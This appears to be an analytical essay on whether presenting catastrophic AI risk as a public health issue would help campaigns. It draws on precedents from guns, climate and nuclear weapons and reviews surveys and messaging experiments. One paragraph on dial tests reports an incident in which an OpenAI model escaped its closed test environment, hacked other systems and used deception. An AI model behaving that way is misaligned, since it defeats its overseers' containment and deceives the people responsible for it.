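The Surgeon General's gun violence advisory had no legal force, and officials could delete it without asking Congress. Its call for a weapons ban may also have made it a more obvious target than a medical report on injuries would have been. The administration also closed the White House Office of Gun Violence Prevention and made cuts at the CDC that affected gun research (Association of Health Care Journalists, *Philly-based organization republishes Surgeon General's gun violence advisory*, 2025).

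The final 2026 budget kept $12.5 million each for gun research at the CDC and the NIH, although the president and the House of Representatives had both proposed eliminating the CDC's share, according to COSSA's *Analysis of the Final FY 2026 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026). Congress also kept the Dickey Amendment, which the House Appropriations Committee listed among the law's achievements. The CDC can study guns, but it still has to avoid anything that looks like promoting gun control.

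### Greenhouse gases

Climate policy is the clearest case of a health claim creating legal power. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to regulate vehicle emissions that contribute to air pollution "which may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". In 2007 the Supreme Court rejected the agency's refusal to consider whether greenhouse gases fit that description. In December 2009 the EPA concluded that six of them did, a decision known as the endangerment finding.

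In 2010 the EPA issued its first greenhouse gas standards for vehicles, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026). The agency later made similar findings for power plants and for oil and gas facilities.

The word "health" mattered to the EPA's finding because Congress had put it in the Clean Air Act decades earlier and attached a duty to regulate. Persuasion doesn't explain the finding, since researchers had barely begun to test health messages about climate change when the EPA made it. The word "health" may not even have been essential, because the Act also covers "welfare", which it defines to include effects on climate.

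The power also went to an environmental agency. The CDC has a climate and health programme, but its work is to help states and territories study possible health effects. The programme's 2026 budget is $10 million, about 0.1% of the CDC's total.

The EPA repealed the finding in February 2026, along with all federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, the agency argued that the Act covers only pollutants with immediate and direct local or regional effects, that emissions from new American vehicles are too small to endanger anyone, and that regulating them is costly and futile.

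When the EPA first proposed repealing the endangerment finding, it also argued that climate science was too uncertain. The final version does not discuss climate science, according to *The Legal Case Against the EPA's Rescission of the Endangerment Finding*. The agency could therefore give up its authority without having to show that climate change is harmless. The FDA's defeat over tobacco also depended on what Congress had authorised.

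Health organisations are now suing to reverse the repeal, with the American Public Health Association leading one group of plaintiffs. Twenty-four states have brought another case. Davis Polk, a law firm, expects the dispute to reach the Supreme Court. But as of August 2026 the appeals court had not yet scheduled the main arguments, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a post on Watts Up With That?, a blog that opposes mainstream climate science.

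If judges agree that the Clean Air Act doesn't cover greenhouse gases, a future EPA would need a new law to restore the endangerment finding, whereas a future Surgeon General could republish the advisory on guns in a day.

A strong health case did not protect the policy from a government that wanted to end it, and the losses may include health benefits unrelated to climate. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimates that repealing the standards for cars and power plants will cause extra air pollution, costing about $780 billion on top of the lost climate benefits.

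### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear war is the closest parallel to catastrophic AI risk in scale, and doctors have campaigned against it for more than four decades. Their main organisation, International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985. The WHO published reports on the health effects of nuclear war in 1983 and 1987. According to IPPNW's *Effects of nuclear war on public health* (2025), the World Health Assembly, where the WHO's member states make decisions, then agreed unanimously that nuclear weapons were the greatest immediate threat to human health and welfare.

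In May 1993 the Assembly tried to take the argument further by asking the International Court of Justice whether using nuclear weapons would break international law "in view of the health and environmental effects". IPPNW and two other groups had led a campaign to bring the issue to the Court (IPPNW, *Advisory Opinion of the International Court of Justice on Nuclear Weapons*, 2026).

In *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the International Court of Justice refused, by 11 votes to 3, to answer the WHO's question about whether using nuclear weapons was lawful. A specialised agency such as the WHO can ask the Court only about matters within its own work. The judges accepted that the WHO could deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons and take measures to protect people. But they reasoned that it would have to treat the injured the same way whether or not the attack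 was lawful, so it did not need a ruling on legality to do its work.

The majority also relied on the principle of speciality, under which international organisations have only the powers that states give them for particular purposes, plus any others they need to fulfil those purposes. States had given the WHO responsibility for health and left disarmament and the use of force to the United Nations. The WHO's own lawyer had repeatedly warned the Assembly that the question was outside its powers.

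One of the dissenting judges, Christopher Weeramantry, thought the majority had defined the WHO's remit too narrowly. He argued that a country hit by a nuclear attack would have to turn to the WHO because its own health services would have collapsed. Since the WHO would have to respond to such an attack, he considered the attack's legality a proper concern for the organisation.

On the same day, the International Court of Justice did answer a similar question from the UN General Assembly, in *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996). It found that using nuclear weapons would generally break international law, but could not decide whether this applied when a state's survival was at stake. The WHO's request therefore failed because it came from a health body rather than a political one, even though the weapons and their effects were the same.

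The WHO published nothing more on the subject after a 1993 report, and its mandate for this work lapsed in 2020 as part of a routine review. IPPNW proposed a new mandate in July 2024. Pacific island states and Kazakhstan led the diplomatic work, and 135 medical journals published an editorial in support, according to *We need to end nuclear weapons, before they end us* (Zielinski, Haines and Ruff, 2025).

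In May 2025 the Assembly approved the mandate by 86 votes to 14, with 28 abstentions. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it. Russia, North Korea, France and the United Kingdom voted against it, and China, India, Israel and Pakistan abstained. Health Policy Watch's *US Absence Casts Shadow Over 'Historic' World Health Assembly* reported that the United States was not at the Assembly.

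Opponents raised practical objections as well as political ones. The British delegate said that a new report would duplicate a study already ordered by the UN General Assembly, when the WHO had to save money. The delegate also doubted that the report could change anyone's understanding of how terrible a nuclear war would be. India questioned whether the WHO was the right forum. *WHO Mandated to Update of 30-Year-Old Review on Health Impacts* (Fletcher, 2025) quotes the reply of the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, that people know the consequences but that "a constant reminder would also be important".

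That reply fits Baumgartner and Jones's view that old information can matter when it becomes prominent again. But the mandate is modest. The draft in the World Health Assembly's *Effects of nuclear war on public health* (2025) calls for the WHO to update its three old reports, work with other bodies and report on its progress in 2029. The WHO estimated the extra cost at $330,000 over four years.

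The physicians' campaign had a well-documented effect on the WHO's agenda, but its effect on nuclear policy is harder to establish. Arsenals shrank greatly after the mid-1980s, when relations between the United States and the Soviet Union were also changing, and nobody can observe what governments would have done without the campaign. The physicians may have influenced leaders or made disarmament more respectable, but a Nobel Prize and a WHO report are not evidence that they reduced arsenals.

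### Who is responsible for catastrophic AI risk?

Governments have mostly given work on AI risk to technology, trade and security bodies. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, is part of the department for science and technology. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. The US Department of Commerce controls exports of advanced chips and includes the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which published a framework for managing AI risks in January 2023.

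In a commentary published that year by the O'Neill Institute, public health lawyers described efforts to regulate AI as diffuse. They noted that the Federal Trade Commission had claimed authority over large language models because the models could affect competition and deceive consumers. Their account of the US bodies beginning to regulate AI includes no health agency.

The names of the testing institutes suggest how governments have come to understand the problem. In 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the US government renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. If Baumgartner and Jones are right, such labels affect which arguments people consider relevant. Someone proposing a role for hospitals might get less attention from a security institute than from a safety institute.

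Health bodies have generally made narrower claims about AI. In May 2023 the WHO raised concerns about developers using patients' data without consent and about racial bias in medical tools. The FDA reviews medical devices that contain AI but has no general authority over the companies that build the underlying models. This work can prevent injuries to patients without covering a model that helps someone make a weapon.

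Doctors outside government have gone further. The Lancet Commission asked for a permanent monitor of major threats, and Physicians for AI Safety wants independent testing. IPPNW's newsletter *Vital Signs* (2026) warned that AI in nuclear command systems makes war more likely. It argued that nobody can reverse the military's adoption of AI and so proposed abolishing nuclear weapons, which would place no restrictions on AI developers.

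### What health agencies could add

Public health workers can help most with biological threats. If someone used AI to design a virus, doctors and laboratories would probably detect the first cases, and they could begin to respond before anyone knew who had made it. Outbreak surveillance is useful whether a disease comes from an animal, an accident or an attack, so governments can fund it without agreeing about AI.

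International rules could also speed up the response. Under the Pandemic Agreement of 2025, drug companies that join a system for sharing information about dangerous microbes would give the WHO rapid access to 20% of the pandemic vaccines, tests and medicines they produce, as they make them (CIDRAP, *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*). This could save many lives after an engineered outbreak if enough companies took part.

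Health agencies also have long experience of collecting reports of harm. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, companies sold the sedative thalidomide to pregnant women in 46 countries as a treatment for morning sickness, and an estimated 10,000 to 12,000 babies were born with severely malformed limbs. In 1963 the World Health Assembly called on countries to collect reports of serious drug reactions systematically. An agency that combined reports from many towns could recognise a pattern that a doctor who saw only one case might miss.

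A similar system for AI could collect reports of unauthorised access, dangerous biological advice and failures in hospitals. In the Australian incident that Physicians for AI Safety describes, the agency responsible for the health portal could have learned of the breach sooner if there had been a fixed deadline and a named recipient for reports.

Drug regulators can demand reports from companies because they can refuse or withdraw permission to sell a drug, but health agencies have no such power over most AI developers. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office rather than a health authority. A separate reporting system run by health agencies would need access to those reports or its own legal power to require reports.

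Reporting systems are also slow to change. According to Health Policy Watch's *The Overlooked Decisions of the 79th World Health Assembly*, the Assembly did not substantially update its 1963 framework for drug reactions until 2026. An AI reporting system would probably need revision every year or two, since developers keep giving their models new abilities. It would also have to rely heavily on reports of near misses, because a catastrophe might not follow a long series of smaller injuries that officials could count.

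The World Court's reasoning suggests that the WHO could study how many people an AI-designed epidemic would kill and help countries prepare for one. Ruling on whether a company may train a particular model would be much harder to justify as health work. States could give the WHO that authority in a new treaty, as they expanded its role in tobacco control, but the treaty would matter only if the countries with the largest AI companies joined. The nuclear vote is discouraging because no nuclear-armed state supported the mandate, even though it was only for a study.

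Money is another constraint. The WHO's member states agreed in 2025 to raise their required contributions by 20%, but the organisation was losing the United States as a member. Opponents of the nuclear study objected on budget grounds even though it cost less than $100,000 a year. In the United States, the president proposed cutting the CDC's 2026 budget from $9.2 billion to $4.3 billion. Congress kept it almost unchanged, but an agency facing such proposals may be reluctant to take on a new and disputed subject.

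A health agency that took on AI risk could also endanger its other work. Gun research was a small part of the CDC's budget in 1996, yet it led Congress to pass the Dickey Amendment, which for decades restricted what the agency could say and do. AI companies are richer than gun manufacturers, and a few sentences in a spending bill could stop the CDC from promoting AI regulation. Officials who remember the Dickey Amendment might avoid the subject even without a formal ban.

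It may be more practical to leave the power to inspect and stop developers with a technology or security agency and require that agency to tell health officials about biological threats and serious incidents. Hospitals and laboratories could then prepare without Congress giving health officials authority over software. The agency would have to share this information promptly, which could be difficult when the evidence is secret or a developer considers it commercially sensitive.

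## What do experiments on AI risk messages show?

The main experiments on AI risk messages don't compare a health frame for catastrophic AI risk with another frame, so they can't show how much emphasizing health would add. The closest studies compare messages about different dangers, such as job losses and extinction, or measure opinions before and after people read or hear a warning. They suggest that warnings about catastrophe can make people more worried, at least briefly, but that warnings about other AI harms are more likely to make them want to act.

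A direct test would compare a health message, a security message and no message, with both messages describing the same danger, such as an AI-designed virus.

### A ranking of 18 messages

In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues asked 1,063 American adults which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025). They wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the best and the worst in each set.

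Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and messages about children also did well. Messages about existential risk scored lowest. That theme ranked last or second-to-last in most demographic groups, but fourth of six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

This method ranks messages well, but it does not measure whether any of them works, because everyone in the study saw a message and the researchers did not ask about attitudes before and after. The hypothetical figures below show the share of people who sign a petition in two towns. If people preferred the messages that worked best on them, both towns would produce the same ranking.

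| Invented result | No message | Extinction message | Mental health message | Jobs message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every message works | 10% | 25% | 28% | 30% |
| Only the jobs message works | 10% | 6% | 8% | 14% |

The American ranking is consistent with either town. A campaigner could use the extinction message with little loss in the first town, but it would do harm in the second.

The test also relied on people to predict their own behaviour. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the risk to their own work as a political issue, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The jobs theme, which ranked first, may therefore lead to less activism than its score suggests.

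The researchers came from a campaigning non-profit, a communications agency and a think tank, and the ranking supports the strategy they recommend. But they take the risk of extinction seriously themselves. They hope that rules such as independent audits and safety testing before release, adopted because of everyday harms, would also reduce catastrophic risks. They acknowledge that politicians might adopt only much smaller measures, such as age limits for chatbots.

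### Do messages about mental health and children count?

The mental health messages present AI in general as a health issue, but not catastrophic AI risk. They describe a different danger from the extinction messages, so comparing the two shows which danger people would rather act on. It does not show whether people would respond better to extinction risk if it were described in terms of health.

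The messages about children are harder to classify. Participants in the focus groups repeatedly mentioned Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers whose suicides the press had linked to chatbots, so some people were probably thinking about a threat to health. Others may have been thinking about schooling, friendship or family life.

Even among the three messages that were clearly about health, results depended heavily on wording. Participants chose two of them as best about as often as worst. The third, which described AI as a good therapist that had made the speaker doubt what was real, scored so poorly that it lowered the average for the whole theme. Because each theme had only three messages, one weak message can make a subject look unpopular.

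Trippenbach and colleagues also looked at Google searches for "AI regulation". There were few until late August 2025, when the press reported on Raine's death and searches rose sharply. Earlier warnings about extinction had produced no such rise. This suggests that a death can interest people in regulation when a warning about the future does not. But the searches do not show whether people wanted stricter rules, and a news story about a real death and a lawsuit is very different from a change of emphasis in a leaflet.

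The researchers offer three explanations for why extinction messages performed poorly: people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to relate to a danger unlike anything they have experienced. These ideas come from research on other subjects, and the researchers acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that the ideas apply to AI.

If the explanations are right, a health frame would help with only one of the three problems. Most adults remember the COVID-19 pandemic, so an engineered epidemic may be easier for them to imagine than a machine taking over the world. Trippenbach and colleagues similarly think that *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, affected viewers partly because many had lived through the Second World War. But a message about a deadly epidemic still reminds people of death, and a health frame may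 make that reminder stronger.

### A British trial with a real petition

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, ran a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults. According to *Money wins quiet fights but votes win louder ones* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, each participant read about one of several AI harms, and the researchers measured their willingness to act. Environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

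The trial is more useful to campaigners than a ranking because it included an action as well as opinions. But the top score is exactly 100, which suggests that the researchers scaled the results to give the best message that score. If so, a score of 14 does not mean that 14% of people were willing to act, and a small difference in behaviour could look large.

In its funding request, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the lab planned to divide participants into eight groups. If it did, each group had about 430 people, and the margin of error on the difference between two groups' signing rates was about 6 percentage points. The request's examples of harms to test include job losses, AI warfare, surveillance and existential risks, but none about health.

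The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) instead reports that the lab found the greatest concern about AI-enabled warfare. Both accounts could be correct if warfare worried people most but environmental harm made them most willing to act. The network adds that warfare is "therefore" the most likely cause of protest. This does not follow, because people may not think they can do anything about the harm that worries them most, whereas they can take a problem like a data centre in their town to the local council.

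The LessWrong post also reports that anger was the only emotion that predicted action. This may be a problem for health frames, since the health article in the 2010 climate experiment was notable for making people hopeful. But people already inclined to protest may have been angrier to begin with, so the result does not show that making readers angry would make them act.

The British trial, like the American ranking, compared different dangers rather than different ways of describing one danger. Together they are fairly good evidence that extinction is a poor subject for a campaign that could be about something else. They are less useful to doctors who specifically want to talk about extinction and need to know how.

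### Thirty-two messages about bias

*Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), by the FrameWorks Institute, contains the largest set of tests with a no-message control. The institute, an American non-profit that studies how to communicate about social issues, surveyed 7,867 adults in three rounds between July 2022 and March 2023. It tested 32 short texts, including definitions of AI, metaphors, and appeals to fairness, rights, justice and responsibility.

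None of the texts used a health frame. Several included an appeal to protect the "wellbeing of the general public", but the harm they described was bias against Black, Brown and low-income communities. The institute also used a health insurance example to explain bias in group discussions. Catastrophic risk was not among the subjects.

The results still suggest how much a short text about AI can change people's views. One text compared AI to an echo of society's biases. Compared with no message, it raised agreement that biased generative AI causes harm by 1.75%, and by 6.5% when it also mentioned the interests of powerful people. The belief that AI does not need humans fell by several percent when people were told that humans are involved at every stage.

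FrameWorks Institute's surveys asked about support for policies, but the charts it published to support its recommendations show only changes in understanding. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 225 people, so the margin of error on a difference between two groups was about 0.18 standard deviations, which is larger than many realistic effects on policy support. The surveys mostly took place before chatbots became familiar, when it was easier to tell people something new about AI.

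### What a warning about catastrophe does

*Money wins quiet fights but votes win louder ones* summarises experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Reading about existential risk made participants more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about the harm AI is already causing. This is evidence against the worry, sometimes raised by campaigners, that talk of extinction distracts people from it.

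This does not contradict the rankings, because a message can raise concern about extinction and still be less likely than another message to make someone sign a petition. The result is also reassuring for doctors, who might fear that warnings about mass death make the public care less about biased diagnostic tools or unsafe chatbot advice.

For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans extracts from three alarming articles about AI. One extract warned that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. They chose alarming articles partly because earlier work by Palm and colleagues suggested that focusing on risk can affect how people see AI.

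After reading the articles, people viewed AI's effect on society more negatively. Their answers were about 147,000 times as likely if opinions had changed as if they had not, which is extremely strong evidence of a change but doesn't show how large it was. The evidence on whether their fear of losing control of AI changed was inconclusive, even though catastrophe was a main subject of the articles.

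People also became less confident that testing can make AI safe, which might be a problem for campaigners who want governments to require safety tests. But the researchers asked different questions about testing and loss of control before and after the reading, and people may have given more pessimistic answers because the second set was harder to answer optimistically. The result about society is more reliable because that question was the same both times.

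The alarming articles were a side test. In the main experiment, 718 other people read ordinary articles about AI. Some versions described the systems in human terms, such as saying they "think", and others gave the same facts without such language. The wording made little or no difference to opinions. Of these studies, this one comes closest to separating the effect of emphasis from that of information, and it suggests that a text's content matters more than its style. But presenting AI risk as a health issue instead of a security issue is a bigger change than replacing verbs, so it could have a bigger effect.

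In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) also measured views before and after a warning. They surveyed people at a Harvard talk in March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Soares co-wrote. The 13-minute talk was followed by a 35-minute conversation, in which Kestin raised objections, and then by audience questions.

Eighty-nine people answered both surveys, which asked how likely AI was to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies faced little outside interference. Their median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, but this makes the change look larger than it was, because people chose from wide bands, such as 40–60%, and the median moved up by one band. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 did not change their answer. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the subject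 before.

| How much people already knew about the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The event had the largest effect on people who knew least, as we would expect if they were learning from it. The four groups had similar estimates beforehand, so greater initial worry does not explain why better-informed people changed less. But the groups are tiny, and the fall among experts comes from two people.

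The audience was also more concerned about AI than the public to begin with. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. Of the 129 people who answered the first survey, 40 could not be matched to an answer in the second, and the talk may have persuaded them less. Those who answered the second survey had just listened to a speaker whose views they knew, which may have affected their answers even though the survey was anonymous. Kestin and Soares also had no comparison group and did not follow people up, so the survey shows only that a long discussion can change an interested audience's views for an hour or so.

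In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, 1,794 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia each read a story about harm from AI. Every story increased concern, and stories about an identifiable victim increased it more than stories about statistics. Doctors are used to explaining a disease through one patient, so they may tell such stories better than engineers. But catastrophic AI risk has no victims yet, and readers may see an invented one as science fiction.

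### Did concern about loss of control fall by half?

The LessWrong post claims that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, despite more warnings about extinction. It attributes the finding to a survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries by the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns on AI. If true, this would be a reason to doubt that warnings about extinction work at all.

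Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) is based on a survey conducted in June 2025. A single survey cannot show a change over two years, so the 67% presumably comes from another one, which the post does not identify. That survey may have covered different countries or used a different question. For example, more people will say they are concerned about loss of control when asked about it directly than will choose it from a list of worries.

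Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for the foundation, draw the opposite conclusion from the same 2025 survey. They cite it alongside a 2023 British government survey and write that concern about loss of control is "holding steady", at around 60%. A collapse in concern would have supported their argument against extinction messages, so they would have had good reason to mention one.

Broader polling does not show a collapse in concern either. Ipsos (2026), which tracks attitudes in 32 countries, found that opinions about AI had changed little since a sudden shift between its 2022 and 2023 surveys. Its headline questions are about excitement and nervousness, so fear of losing control could have fallen without changing the answers much. But the claim that concern halved is too poorly supported to use as evidence about any message.

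### How much support is left to win?

Support for regulating AI is already high, which limits how much any framing can increase it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Support for regulation was strong in all seven countries and highest in China, the United Kingdom and the United States.

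The researchers also asked people to choose between pairs of invented proposals. People chose proposals that put safety ahead of innovation more often, by 12 percentage points. This preference was especially strong in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, and among people who thought AI was risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally. Raising concern might therefore raise support, but people who already prefer strict rules may also be more inclined to describe a technology as risky.

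National polls had similar results. The LessWrong post cites an October 2025 Gallup poll in which 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security, even if those rules slowed development. *UK Compass*, based on focus groups and a survey of 2,774 British adults, reports overwhelming support for more active regulation. *AI and the future of work* (Duffy, Simperl and Cohen, May 2026) reports that seven in ten people in the UK were worried about AI's economic effects. None of these results is specifically about mass death, and people who want rules on data security may not support limits on how powerful AI can become.

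Political differences also appear small. Lundgren and Tallberg found no association between left–right ideology and support for regulation. *What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M., reports that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI in an American study by Clearer Thinking. Ideology is only a rough guide to party, but studies like these would probably have detected a gap between the parties close to the size of the one on climate change.

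Campaigners may therefore need a separate argument for conservatives less on AI than on climate change. A health frame could even create a divide if Republicans associated it with public health agencies they distrust. In the American ranking, messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants. This weakly suggests that such messages might suit Republicans better than a health frame.

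A health frame might do more to raise the priority people give to AI. Trippenbach and colleagues found that the public ranks AI below war, climate change, unemployment and mental health as a national problem. Someone who already cares about mental health might pay more attention to AI after learning that the two are connected. Catastrophic risk would have to be linked to something like pandemics instead, and the studies did not test whether that link would raise the priority of AI.

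In the Clearer Thinking study, 55% of participants were highly concerned about AI's effects on society, and only 2.4% were more worried about themselves than about society. This suggests that a message about the health of the whole population would fit their worries better than one about the reader's own chance of falling ill.

### When health is the other side's argument

Unlike supporters of tobacco and coal, supporters of AI also use health arguments, and can point to new drugs, earlier diagnosis and help for overworked doctors. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites earlier research in which influential groups were optimistic about AI's benefits, including advances in health care. A health warning about AI could therefore remind people, particularly policymakers, of these benefits.

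Good news about AI can weaken support for regulating it, according to an experiment on messages about its environmental effects. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed such messages to 2,142 Americans. Positive messages made people more optimistic about those effects, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for adopting AI. If news of medical benefits works the same way, a doctor's warning about AI could lose some of its effect when a company replies with a story about a cancer drug. A government can encourage medical AI while restricting systems that could help someone make a virus, but a campaigner would have to explain that the two are compatible.

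### Doctors and legislators

None of these experiments varied whether the message came from a doctor, so they don't measure how much a medical messenger would help. The Harvard event can't separate the speaker's effect from the argument's, and the ranking and the bias tests focused on the text. The best indirect evidence is about AI developers, a rival messenger. In the five-country survey, 42% of people thought developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did. Doctors may start with an advantage over companies, if people trust them on a subject outside medicine.

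Evidence about legislators is also thin. According to the LessWrong post, ControlAI, a campaign group with a team of three, used the argument about catastrophic risk to persuade more than 100 parliamentarians from different parties to support AI safety measures publicly. This suggests that extinction may be a better subject for private meetings with politicians than for a petition. In a meeting, a campaigner can spend half an hour explaining an unfamiliar danger and answering objections.

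But the figure has no comparison group. It does not show how many parliamentarians refused, how many already agreed, or whether a health argument would have worked better. Signing a statement is also much less politically risky than voting for a law that a large industry opposes. A fairer test would randomly assign legislators to receive a briefing on the same danger from a doctor, an AI researcher or a security expert, then record who agreed to a meeting and how they later voted.

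Surveys show what some officials think, but not what would change their minds. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports on a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, in which 61% of respondents put the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe at or above the threshold they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. The survey had 111 respondents, according to IST's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, so the margin of error is about 9 points even if they were typical of their profession. These officials reached that view while working in security, and a health argument might add little to what they have already considered.

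A message that does well in a survey of ordinary voters may do less well with policymakers and other influential people. Lundgren and Tallberg compared respondents who were highly educated, had high incomes and worked in managerial or professional jobs with everyone else. This elite group had a weaker preference for safety over innovation, although it was more in favour of government authority over technology companies.

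## How far does the evidence from climate, guns and tobacco apply to AI?

Campaigns on climate, guns and tobacco are a good guide to AI only where the problems are alike, and some catastrophic AI risks resemble those problems more than others. A virus designed with AI's help is fairly similar, because doctors already know how epidemics kill and how to limit them. An AI system that escapes its developers' control bears little resemblance. Psychological harm from chatbots is the most similar, but although it can be deadly, it is not a catastrophe on the scale of the other two.

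### Six features that may help a health argument

The table compares the cases on six features that plausibly make a health frame work. Nobody has measured how much each feature matters, so a health frame would not necessarily work better in a case with four of them than in a case with three.

| Feature | Tobacco | Guns | Climate | AI-assisted biological weapons | Loss of control of AI | Psychological harm from chatbots |
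|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths to count now | Yes | Yes | Partly, from estimates | No | No | A few reported cases |
| Agreed cause | Yes, eventually | No | Among scientists | Partly | No | Disputed |
| Remedy with visible health gains | Yes | Some | Yes | Some | No | Probably |
| Trusted messengers | Yes | Not for many gun owners | Mixed | Yes, on outbreaks | Unclear | Yes |
| Identifiable industry | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
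| Opinion not fixed by party | Mostly | No | No | So far | So far | So far |

A real incident may partly make up for the lack of deaths. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious played messages about AI to groups of conservatives and liberals, who turned a dial to show their reactions. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that this convinced liberals fairly well but not conservatives. The second script described an incident involving Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, in which an OpenAI model escaped its closed test environment, hacked others and used deception. Both groups then found catastrophe much more plausible.

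The firm changed other parts of the script at the same time and had no randomised comparison group, so the incident may not explain the whole result. The result still fits the surge in searches for "AI regulation" after news of a teenager's suicide, which Trippenbach and colleagues described. Doctors who want to warn about AI could start with something that has already happened, although the incident Engagious used involved hacking, not health.

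The cause of harm is harder to agree on for AI. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three AI risks, out of 24, that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8% of the experts chose them. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5% on average. In another survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts named the top misconception about catastrophic risk. One answered that people rule it out as impossible, while another thought that unethical corporations were a more pressing problem than evil AI. Doctors who warned about smoking after 1964 could cite a government committee's conclusion about lung cancer, but doctors who warn about loss of control of AI have to take a side on a question that experts still dispute.

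In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52% of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents doing so on their own. That favours a message about people using AI to make biological weapons, which is also the danger doctors know most about.

Another advantage of focusing on biological weapons is that some of the remedies, such as outbreak surveillance, would be useful even if no attack happened. Safety tests that stop a company from releasing a dangerous model have no such benefit, and people don't notice the disasters these tests prevent.

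### Messengers, companies and parties

When Washington AI Network asked Americans whether they trusted doctors or AI more, 63% chose doctors and 16% chose AI (*New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide*, 2026). Respondents were probably thinking about medical advice, so the result provides little evidence that they would believe a doctor's forecast about AI. Trust may also depend on political party. In an October 2025 survey of 2,519 American adults, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that AI was not a polarised issue, but that Democrats and Republicans differed in how far they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind.

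AI companies are an easy opponent to identify, and 74% of Americans in the Quinnipiac poll had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. But unlike tobacco executives, the leaders of several AI companies have themselves warned of catastrophe and called for a slowdown. Campaigners can't expose a danger that these leaders have already made public, but they can ask why the companies keep building the product.

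Opinion about AI has not divided sharply by party, but it may be starting to. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to find out why AI had not become strongly polarising. In a poll by YouGov (2026) in late May and early June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. By October, about three-quarters of Democrats but about half of Republicans thought it was developing too fast, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

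Different pollsters ran those two surveys, so the gap may not have grown from 5 points to about 25. But YouGov's September poll, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), found a similarly large gap, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling AI's risks very serious. Politicians have also begun to take sides. President Trump opposes slowing AI down, and *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Democrats are turning anxiety about AI into a campaign theme.

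Democrats and Republicans were closer on particular rules, at least in June. The AI Policy Institute, a group that studies and promotes AI policy, surveyed 1,007 likely voters for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). It found that 87% of Democrats and 82% of Republicans agreed that Congress should address the risk of losing control of AI. People readily agree with a statement that requires nothing of them, so a Republican who agreed might still oppose an actual bill from a Democratic senator.

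### Is a health frame worth trying?

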